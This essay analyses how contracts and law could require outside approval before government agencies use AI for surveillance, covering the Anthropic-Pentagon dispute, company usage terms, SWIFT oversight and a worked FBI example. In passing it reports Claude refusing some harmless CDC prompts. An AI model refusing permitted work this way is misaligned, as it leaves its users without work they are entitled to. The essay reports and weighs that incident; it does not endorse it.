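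President Biden's framework for AI in national security, issued in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25, banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It classed real-time biometric tracking for military or police action as "high-impact", which meant an agency had to assess the risks and train the people overseeing the system. The framework did not require a judge's approval, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards.

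President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This adds no approval step, because other laws determine what is unauthorized. If FISA lets an FBI agent search for the professor's messages without a judge's approval, the new memorandum lets the agent use AI to do it. Agency heads are responsible for compliance, and nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum.

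The memorandum ordered a governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, by early September. It also told agencies to make sure no company can block or disable an AI system they depend on. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism is fair on surveillance, but the Biden rules had also left agencies to supervise themselves.

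The Constitution sometimes requires a warrant when no statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a federal appeals court ruling that Baltimore police needed a warrant to film much of the city from the air for 12 hours a day. But federal courts have generally allowed warrantless use of license plate readers, which can now include AI that finds, for example, a "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". One judge wrote that AI could make such surveillance too intrusive at some point, and asked, "But when?" Judges decide this one technology at a time, after police have used it and someone has challenged its use.

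### Approval in stages

A 2019 Senate bill by Chris Coons and Mike Lee would have required federal agents to get a warrant before using facial recognition to track someone for more than 72 hours. Representative Ted Lieu later proposed a warrant rule for police use of facial recognition in general, but neither proposal became law.

Model legislation on "reverse searches" is more useful for AI. In a reverse search, the police start with a clue instead of a suspect and look through many people's data to find one. In September 2025, for example, federal investigators knew a suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover investigator about several exchanges with ChatGPT, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Prosecutors used those exchanges to obtain a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user.

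According to The Regulatory Review, the model legislation would require a judge's approval at each stage of a reverse search, with a higher standard each time. For example, a judge might first let investigators learn how many accounts match the search, then require stronger evidence before they learn any names. The legislation would also limit these searches to serious felonies and require the police to delete data they collected unlawfully.

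The same procedure would suit an AI search of intercepted messages, with a judge approving the release of any identifying details. The judge would know how many people the search had singled out, which a judge deciding an ordinary warrant application cannot know.

| Rule | Trigger | Approver | Standard | Emergency | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live recognition | Police use in a public place | Court or independent authority | Strictly necessary and proportionate, for a listed purpose | Request within 24 hours | After a refusal, stop and delete |
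| EU, recorded footage (from December 2, 2027) | Search for a suspect or convicted person, except initial identification | Court or administrative authority | Strictly necessary for investigating a specific crime | Request within 48 hours in any case | After a refusal, stop and delete |
| Washington State | Live identification or tracking over time | Judge | Warrant; relevance for missing or dead people | No warrant needed | Police must tell the defendant before trial |
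| Massachusetts | Search of a face database | Judge | Relevant and material to an investigation | No order needed if there is a substantial risk of harm | Search goes into yearly counts |
| US national security memorandum (2026) | Any use of AI by a national security agency | No outside approver | Existing law | None of its own | Agency head is accountable; no right to sue |
| Model law on reverse searches | Each stage of the search | Judge | Rises at each stage; serious felonies only | – | Delete unlawfully collected data |

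## What do AI companies' terms say about state surveillance, and have they held?

US federal law does not require intelligence agencies to get outside approval before using AI, so a supplier's terms may contain the only limits set outside the government. In the two best-known tests of such terms, the customer lost a supplier but could turn to another. Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. In 2026, the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop a ban on mass surveillance of Americans.

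### A ban, a promise or a permission

An AI company can ban a specific use, such as tracking people without their consent, even where the law allows it. It can also have the customer promise to obey existing law, or simply permit every lawful use. The last two options allow the same uses. The only difference is that an agency that promised to obey the law also breaks its contract if it breaks the law, so the company could end the deal.

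Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, communications or associations. The ban extends to "analysis of previously collected data", which would cover Section 702 queries. An earlier version listed "covertly tracking, targeting, or surveilling individuals" among its prohibited business uses and did not mention stored data in the same way. The current policy also forbids customers to use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate.

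Read literally, the policy would bar an FBI agent from using Claude to go through the Ohio professor's email. But it lets Anthropic agree on different limits with a government customer if Anthropic judges the contract and safeguards adequate. The Pentagon's version was much looser. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 that version allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

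OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, and the published clauses include all three kinds. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It also quotes a promise that any handling of private information for intelligence work will comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives. After public criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and specified that it covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

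Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and dropped the promise in February 2025. Its general policy for generative AI, revised in December 2024, barred users from tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The January 2025 policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, required users to obey the law and respect people's privacy but did not mention surveillance.

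These are rules for ordinary customers, and government contracts can depart from them. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and four other companies. Just Security reports that the deals put the companies' AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

### What "lawful" and "domestic" let in

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has argued that contracts need no further restrictions because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Whether they do depends on what counts as surveillance, and according to Just Security, the government doesn't count the data it buys or its foreign intelligence programs.

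An agency whose contract allows all lawful uses could therefore run AI over messages collected under Section 702, calls recorded abroad under Executive Order 12333, and location records from a data broker. Tech Policy Press infers from the Pentagon's demand that the government thinks domestic mass surveillance is sometimes legal. The officials' own position is harder to argue with, because they can sincerely call mass surveillance illegal while doing much of what critics mean by the term.

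The word "foreign" can also be interpreted broadly. The Trump administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organizations, and Just Security warns that this creates openings to investigate Americans with even a remote connection to them. The military has directed intelligence work at Americans before. During the Vietnam War, an Army program used about 1,500 agents to target civil rights, antiwar and women's groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

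OpenAI's March 2 additions are stronger than a promise to obey the law, especially on purchased data, but they have several weaknesses. The ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as banning only surveillance that is already illegal. It covers "intentional" and "deliberate" monitoring, so it probably does not cover incidental collection. An older clause forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but almost any intelligence program has some constraint.

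OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This may be the most important limit, since the NSA collects most of the data in question, but neither of the two new clauses that OpenAI quotes contains it. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled explanations that week raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

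OpenAI also maintains that its contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they exist today, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) replied that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the policies from changing. The published text supports the critic on surveillance, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but refers only to "applicable DoD directives" for intelligence. In the same article, Techdirt founder Mike Masnick separately argued that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance" because it permits collection under Executive Order 12333.

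The table applies the wording to four uses. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are interpretations, since no court has ruled on what these clauses cover.

| Use of AI at the Pentagon | All lawful uses | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's terms before the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a foreign official's email, including the professor's replies | Allowed | Allowed, but the NSA would need a new agreement | Allowed |
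| Search stored Section 702 messages for the professor | Allowed if the search meets FISA's rules | Arguably banned as deliberate monitoring | Probably allowed, because one person is not "mass" surveillance |
| Search calls recorded in bulk abroad | Allowed | Allowed unless aimed at Americans | Allowed unless it amounts to mass surveillance of Americans |
| Use purchased location data to list everyone at a protest in Ohio | Allowed, in the government's view | Probably banned | Probably banned |

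None of these contracts binds the FBI, which belongs to the Justice Department. A company would also have difficulty checking what is lawful, because the government interprets surveillance law first, often in secret. Even the FISA court's March 2026 ruling on when a filter counts as a search is still unpublished.

### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon had used Claude for months without treating Anthropic's limits as a danger. It began using versions built for national security work in March 2025, cleared Anthropic for top secret projects after an 18-month review, and in July signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This account comes from the order in the dispute by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

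In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

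Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed mainly over purchased data. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, cites a New York Times report that the government wanted to collect and analyze bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their location and web browsing. Scott also cites a New Yorker story suggesting that Anthropic was willing to let its AI analyze Section 702 data, including Americans' messages. If so, the company's limits would not have prohibited the Section 702 searches that Congress and the FISA court have argued about for years.

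On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

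The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that the contractor ban had no basis in statute. The formal designation followed on March 3. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, had written the risk assessment, though the department's rules assigned that job to its top intelligence official. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

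The designation relied on two statutes that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and it filed both cases on March 9. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. On June 3, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's request for reconsideration, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026).

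Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes officials defending the designation in May while trying to work out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, against cyber threats. News reports cited in the California order indicated that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos.

### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the statute was aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

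Much of the ruling was based on how little control Anthropic had. The ban on mass surveillance was purely contractual. Once the Pentagon had a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down, or see the prompts or the risk score that a monitoring tool gave each one. These facts helped the company in court because they undercut the claim that it might disable Claude during an operation. They also mean that Anthropic would have had little chance of discovering a breach. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon broke the ban, but the terms depended almost entirely on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them.

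In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing such a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

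Lin had taken a milder view of similar evidence. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation while talking to a software vendor. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

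The courts' readings of the law are easier to reconcile than their readings of the facts, because "any person" is much broader than "adversary". The courts also disagreed about free speech. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI.

After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. The September ruling left the second designation in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.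 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

### Why the ruling affects other suppliers

The majority's definitions would cover almost any control that a company keeps over its model. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition required bad intent. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

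Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, under the majority's reading, a contractor poses a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk, if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She thought Congress had been worried about hostile actors who use deception.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement keeps the models on cloud servers, where the company runs its own safety software and can update the classifiers, which are programs that check how people use the model. Cleared OpenAI staff also take part in the work. OpenAI argues, with some reason, that this makes its red lines easier to enforce than a usage policy alone would. But software that can block a request fits the majority's definition of "deny" at least as well as a clause that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The same would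 be true of a model that refused to search Americans' messages without proof of a judge's approval.

The ruling does not make OpenAI's controls unlawful, since the Pentagon accepted them, but it means that a supplier's limits may last only as long as the defense secretary tolerates them. To exclude a supplier, the secretary must still find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must give the company a chance to respond. The statute only allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier, not to force it to remove a restriction. A company can therefore still refuse if it can afford to lose the Pentagon's business and that of contractors who use its product in Pentagon work.

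### Microsoft and the Israeli phone recordings

Microsoft had more power over its customer because it hosted the data. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, had stored recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In May, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate.

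The investigators did not read the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They relied on the company's business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. The records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, such as the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He cited Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians.

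By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that it had transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data center within days of the first story, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

Microsoft's cutoff of the unit is the best evidence that a company will sometimes enforce its terms against a state, even a valuable customer, though it does little to show that the terms protect the people under surveillance. Journalists with inside sources discovered the breach, which Microsoft's earlier review had missed. Seven weeks passed between the first report and the cutoff, which gave the unit plenty of time to copy its files. Even after the cutoff, Microsoft had no way to make the unit delete the recordings or stop listening to them.

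A promise like Microsoft's not to look at customers' content is also an obstacle for any supplier that wants to enforce limits on surveillance. Most customers want that promise, including governments with legitimate secrets.

### Who should decide what is allowed?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious argument behind this accusation is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026) makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer writes that a company may criticize the Pentagon or decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential technology creates uncertainty in operations.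 The refused prompts at the public health agency give this worry some basis, because they show that a company's rules can block harmless work too.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to accept the government's view of operations. According to a partial transcript of a staff meeting quoted by Techdirt, he mentioned military action in Iran and Venezuela and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

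Anthropic accepted more of this argument than the public dispute suggested. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. The company's narrower claim was that the law has not caught up with a few uses of AI. Amodei's example was AI that assembles purchased records "into a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale.

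The democratic argument against supplier limits is weakest for purchased data, because Congress has not decided the question and the agencies are relying on their own reading of court rulings about other issues. The argument is stronger for Section 702, which Congress has debated and amended several times. A supplier that refused every use of Section 702 data would be overriding a choice that elected representatives made.

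Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, points out that the government can stop buying from the company at any time but cannot bypass the procurement system that Congress created. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. According to Lawfare, Claude does raise some real questions about a vendor's reliability. On this view, a company may refuse, the government may buy elsewhere, and neither may punish the other. That seems fair to both, but it does little to protect the people whose data is at stake if another company will supply the same capability.

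A company's refusal can still have some effect. Within days of breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's clause on purchased data, the issue over which its talks with Anthropic had reportedly failed. The clause is weaker than a flat ban, but it might not exist if Anthropic had quietly given in.

Company terms are nevertheless an unreliable way to protect people's rights. Google withdrew its surveillance pledge without needing permission, and Anthropic decides for itself when to loosen its rules for a government customer. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its red lines. The executive who answered would have been a kind of outside approver, but one who heard only the Pentagon's account and whose company had a contract worth up to $200 million at stake.

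## Which authorization steps could be written into access terms?

A contract could require nearly every step of a judicial-style authorization, with an approver better placed than a company executive deciding over the phone. Two older arrangements show how much the details matter. Outside overseers check every search the US Treasury makes of international bank messages and can block any of them. In the early 2000s, by contrast, three phone companies under contract to the FBI placed employees in its offices who handed over records without legal process.

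### Overseers for bank messages

After the September 11 attacks, the Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over messages for terrorism investigations. According to FindLaw, early safeguards required analysts to explain how a target was connected to a terrorism investigation before searching, and let SWIFT's own auditors watch searches in real time and block them. BetaNews' *EU, US Laws Clash Once Again on Personal Privacy* (2006) quotes European regulators' opinion that the secret transfers broke European data protection principles, partly because no public authority could check them independently.

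The present system rests on a 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers three years in which Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches. The software is designed not to run a search until the analyst enters the search's link to terrorism. Three full-time overseers chosen by SWIFT and one chosen by the Commission reviewed every search within a working day, and most as they happened. They questioned 697 searches and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. The Treasury shares no results until the overseers have finished their review.

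Four people reviewed about 9,900 searches a year, more than the 7,413 searches for Americans that the FBI reported in 2025. Outside review of every such search therefore looks practical, though the FBI's reasons for searching might take longer to check. The reviewers blocked only 0.4% of searches, but that figure is as hard to interpret as the FISA court's refusal rate.

The evidence that the overseers catch every improper search is weaker. emptywheel's *SWIFT* objects that the overseers share offices with the analysts, and that European audits found the actual requests were oral, so nobody could audit them. The 2022 reviewers checked 20 randomly chosen searches and found no violations. If one search in seven had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still contain no violations about 5% of the time.

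### Trigger, grounds, scope and expiry

The agency should need approval before the AI's output singles out an American, or anyone who might be one. A clause that applied only when someone typed an American's name would repeat the mistake that kept the FBI's participants filter outside the rules. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) suggests something similar for OpenAI's ban on "intentional" surveillance. The contract could treat producing information about a particular person as a regulated event, even if the information is a by-product of a broader task.

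The Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' association, proposes in its *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that AI uses be sorted into incidental, supporting and core. It wants the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to apply its AI clause only to core uses. That might reduce paperwork, but an "incidental" AI feature in an email program could still single out the Ohio professor. For surveillance, the tiers should depend on what happens to the person. Translating a message that an analyst has already opened would need no new approval. Singling out an American would need approval from an outsider, and singling out a journalist or politician would need approval from a judge where the law provides for one.

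The agency should state its purpose and the supporting facts before the AI starts. The Treasury's software and the FBI's 2023 system both require a reason first, and their records support copying that rule. The Carter Page case is a good reason to add a line for contrary facts.

An individual FISA order names its target, but an AI authorization also needs to limit the number of searches and the number of people searched. An agent running one search a second would match the Treasury's three years of searches in just over eight hours. The clause should also limit how far the agent may follow connections from one person to another. In the 2000s, the FBI asked phone companies for the "communities of interest" of phone numbers, a practice whose details are classified. It included these requests in more than 250 national security letters and 350 grand jury subpoenas, often as standard attachments,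 without consistently checking whether the numbers were relevant.

A FISA order against a U.S. person can last up to 90 days, which is long for software that may finish its task in an afternoon. A month would be enough for most tasks. A request for more time should report what the AI has found so far, including results that weaken the case. FISA's renewal rule alone would not be enough, because the Carter Page renewals repeated the first application's errors.

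### Emergency use

The same FBI program shows the risk of letting an agency act first and promise approval later. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told Congress that after September 11 the FBI began asking phone companies for records in letters that promised grand jury subpoenas. From March 2003 to November 2006, one headquarters unit issued at least 722 such letters covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. Many of the cases were not emergencies, and in most of them nobody had asked for a subpoena.

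After the inspector general began asking questions, the FBI tried to authorize its collection retroactively by issuing 11 blanket demands for records it already had, in some instances for more than three years. The FBI did not disclose this in any of them, and the law did not allow retroactive demands. It eventually deleted records for nearly a fifth of the numbers involved.

FISA's emergency rule, which gives the government seven days to apply to a judge, is a better model, and a contract for AI could be stricter. A senior official would sign a statement describing the emergency, the agency would apply for approval within 24 hours, and its access to the results would end after 72 hours unless the approver agreed. The 72-hour limit would avoid the gap in the EU's rule on live facial recognition, which sets no deadline for the decision. The application should also disclose that the AI has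 already run.

### Records, audits and suspension

Italy's contracts with the spyware company Paragon limited surveillance but did not secure a workable way to check compliance. Paragon sold a phone-hacking tool to the country's domestic and foreign intelligence services on terms that barred them from targeting journalists or human rights activists. In January 2025, Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, revealed that WhatsApp had sent a warning of an attack with the tool. According to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*, Paragon offered to help find out whether anyone had used the tool against journalists in Italy, but the security services refused, calling the method too invasive and incompatible with national security requirements. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the proposed method was an audit of the system's logs.

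A parliamentary committee concluded that the services had not spied on Cancellato or broken the contracts. Prosecutors later confirmed that someone had targeted Cancellato, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The committee also found that the services had spied, apparently legally, on activists who rescue migrants at sea. That seems hard to reconcile with a ban on targeting human rights activists, unless the committee didn't class the rescuers as such.

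The parties should therefore agree on the auditors, their security clearances and their method before they sign. The Treasury program shows that this can work with secret data. The European reviewers signed nondisclosure agreements and had access to the logs of every search, though the Treasury withheld some details of current investigations.

The contract should also specify who holds the log. Commenters on GSA's draft clause asked the agency not to treat system logs as part of an AI's output, according to a summary by Alston & Bird. The final version excludes "technical system-level generated information" from outputs, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. But the final version also defines a category of records that reveal how the government works. A log of surveillance searches would almost certainly fall into that category,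 so the contract should give the auditor an explicit right to read it.

The agency should report violations to the auditor within a fixed time, such as the 72 hours that GSA gives contractors. Self-reporting is worth adopting only alongside an audit, since the NSA took more than two years to report some of its worst violations to the FISA court. Yearly totals should include requests that the approver refused or the agency withdrew, because without them outsiders would get another approval rate they cannot interpret.

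When an agency breaks the rules, the auditor should be able to suspend one function and leave the rest running, much as Judge Walton restricted the NSA's searches of phone records in 2009 but let it keep collecting them. A complete cutoff is harder to carry out. Sandvik (2026) writes in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* that Paragon has no technical way to detect misuse or cut off a customer, although the company says its system stops working in about 12 hours without updates. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the U.S. administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it.

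### Who checks the approval?

The government may refuse to show an AI company a classified order, and a company that could read the order would still know little about the case. The company also has a financial interest in keeping the government as a customer. A third party with security clearance or a public body could check the order instead.

| Verifier | What it would see | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
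|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The order, if the government shares it | Phone company staff at the FBI | Depends on the customer's revenue |
| Cleared third party | The reasons for each search and the logs | SWIFT's overseers | May grow close to the analysts |
| Court or inspector general | The full application; the company sees only yes or no | Europol's check of Treasury requests | The company cannot tell if the answer is wrong |

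The phone companies were very poor judges of the FBI's requests for records. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2010) describes the contracts that put their employees in the FBI unit's offices in 2003 and 2004. FBI staff came to see these employees as part of the team. The employees sometimes wrote the emergency letters themselves for agents to sign, or invited agents to look at records on their screens. One senior official told investigators it was "like having the ATM in your living room". The FBI moved them out after the inspector general's 2007 report. Company staff with security clearances who work beside an agency's analysts, as OpenAI's do, may be good at spotting technical faults, but they should not approve searches.

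A third-party auditor needs to be financially independent of the agency it checks. SWIFT hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton as an outside auditor. *Booz Allen Not An Independent Check On SWIFT Surveillance* (2006), by the ACLU and Privacy International, objected to the firm's ties to the US government. An AI contract should say who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor, and should exclude firms that work for the agency. The auditor should also have its own office.

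Europol, the EU's police agency, already gives something close to a yes-or-no certificate. The Treasury sends it a copy of each request for SWIFT's data, along with classified supporting documents. Once Europol confirms that the request is as narrow as possible, SWIFT must supply the data. Europol checked 33 requests in three years, taking two days on average, and never had to ask for more information. But almost half of the leads from the Treasury's searches go to Europol, so it has an interest in approving requests.

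A judge has no such interest, but a contract cannot require the FISA court to hear requests outside its statutory jurisdiction. An inspector general can read the whole case file, but one who approved searches would later have to audit their own decisions. Without a new law, the best arrangement is probably to require a certificate. A court would issue it where the law already provides for a court order, and a security-cleared official outside the agency would issue it in other cases. A separate third party would audit the logs. The company would check only that the certificate is genuine and covers the task, which software could do with a signed token.

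### A suspected spy and an American journalist

Suppose the FBI suspects a trade consultant in Vienna of recruiting American engineers for a foreign intelligence service. The consultant is not American and is already a Section 702 target. Investigators want an AI agent to search the consultant's stored messages for possible recruits. The authorization record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
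|---|---|
| Applicant | The FBI agent in charge of the case, under oath |
| Approver | A cleared certifying officer outside the FBI |
| Purpose | Identify people the consultant is trying to recruit |
| Facts in support | The consultant paid an aerospace engineer through a shell company in March |
| Facts against | The consultant also runs a genuine export business and has many innocent contacts |
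| Data | Section 702 messages to or from the consultant's two accounts, January to June |
| Permitted | Search those messages and rank direct contacts by signs of recruitment |
| Forbidden | Search for contacts of contacts, use purchased data or add anyone to a watchlist |
| Ceiling | 500 searches and 25 people |
| Possible Americans | The FBI sees a number until the approver releases the name |
| Automatic stop | A journalist, lawyer, religious leader or political figure |
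| Emergency | None claimed |
| Expiry | 30 days |
| Log | Every search, opened message and result goes to the outside auditor |

On the second day, the AI agent finds forty emails between the consultant and an American reporter who is working on a story about sanctions and asks detailed questions about export licenses. The emails look like recruitment, so the agent ranks the reporter near the top.

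The agent has stayed within the record so far, because the reporter is a direct contact. The clause on possible Americans applies first, and the investigators see only "Person 7". When the agent then reads an email signature that mentions a newspaper, the automatic stop applies, and the agent must drop Person 7 and notify the auditor.

Suppose it instead drafts a search for people who have been giving the reporter information. The scope clause forbids this because those people are contacts of a contact. Finding a reporter's sources is also outside the stated purpose. The supplier's system should refuse the search and log the attempt.

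The investigators can apply for a new authorization. FBI rules already require the deputy director's approval to search for a journalist, and the contract would also require the outside approver's. The application would have to explain why the reporter's messages are likely to reveal recruitment rather than journalism. Evidence that the consultant had offered the reporter money might be enough, but a long interview would not. If an email suggested that the consultant planned to hurt the reporter, the emergency clause would let the FBI see the name at once and apply afterward.

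The automatic stop depends on the agent recognizing a journalist, which is difficult if the journalist is a freelancer with a private email address. Italy's protection against spyware covers only people on an official register of journalists. The contract should instead cover anyone who gathers news for publication, and the auditor should check some of the people the agent did not flag.

In the closest American precedent, the FBI sought reporters' phone records in three leak investigations without the Attorney General's required approval, and it obtained them in two. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that in one of these, the case agent's own email identified seven numbers as belonging to reporters or media organizations. Still, nothing in the process forced the agent to wait until someone outside the investigation had approved the request. The phone company supplied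 the data, and the FBI kept it in a database for over three years. The prosecutor and the FBI's lawyers learned of it only in June 2008, from the inspector general.

### What the government's own terms require

GSA's AI clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, contains several of the same tools, but they mainly protect the government from its suppliers. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may test a model and suspend its use at any time. A supplier must report within seven days any change that materially weakens its safeguards. None of the published provisions requires outside approval for surveillance.

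The clause also overrides suppliers' conflicting policies and terms of service. An approval rule found only in a company's usage policy might therefore have no effect, so the parties would need to write it into the government's contract or order.

Earlier drafts of GSA's AI contract clause differed on how the government could use AI. Baker Botts, a law firm, reports that the March version allowed use "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing work because of the supplier's policies. The June version limited the government's license to the purposes and scope of work in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June wording would be a good basis for an authorization rule, since the contract could define its purpose to exclude surveillance without a valid certificate. The March version also required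 AI systems to summarize their intermediate steps and show their sources, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). This requirement would help an auditor see how an agent reached the reporter.

How an agency buys AI affects which contract terms it can change. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that agencies ordering through GSA's central schedule inherit the terms GSA negotiated. GSA could therefore cover many agencies by adding an approval rule once. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI used a more flexible type of agreement, in which the two sides negotiate everything, including how to settle disputes.

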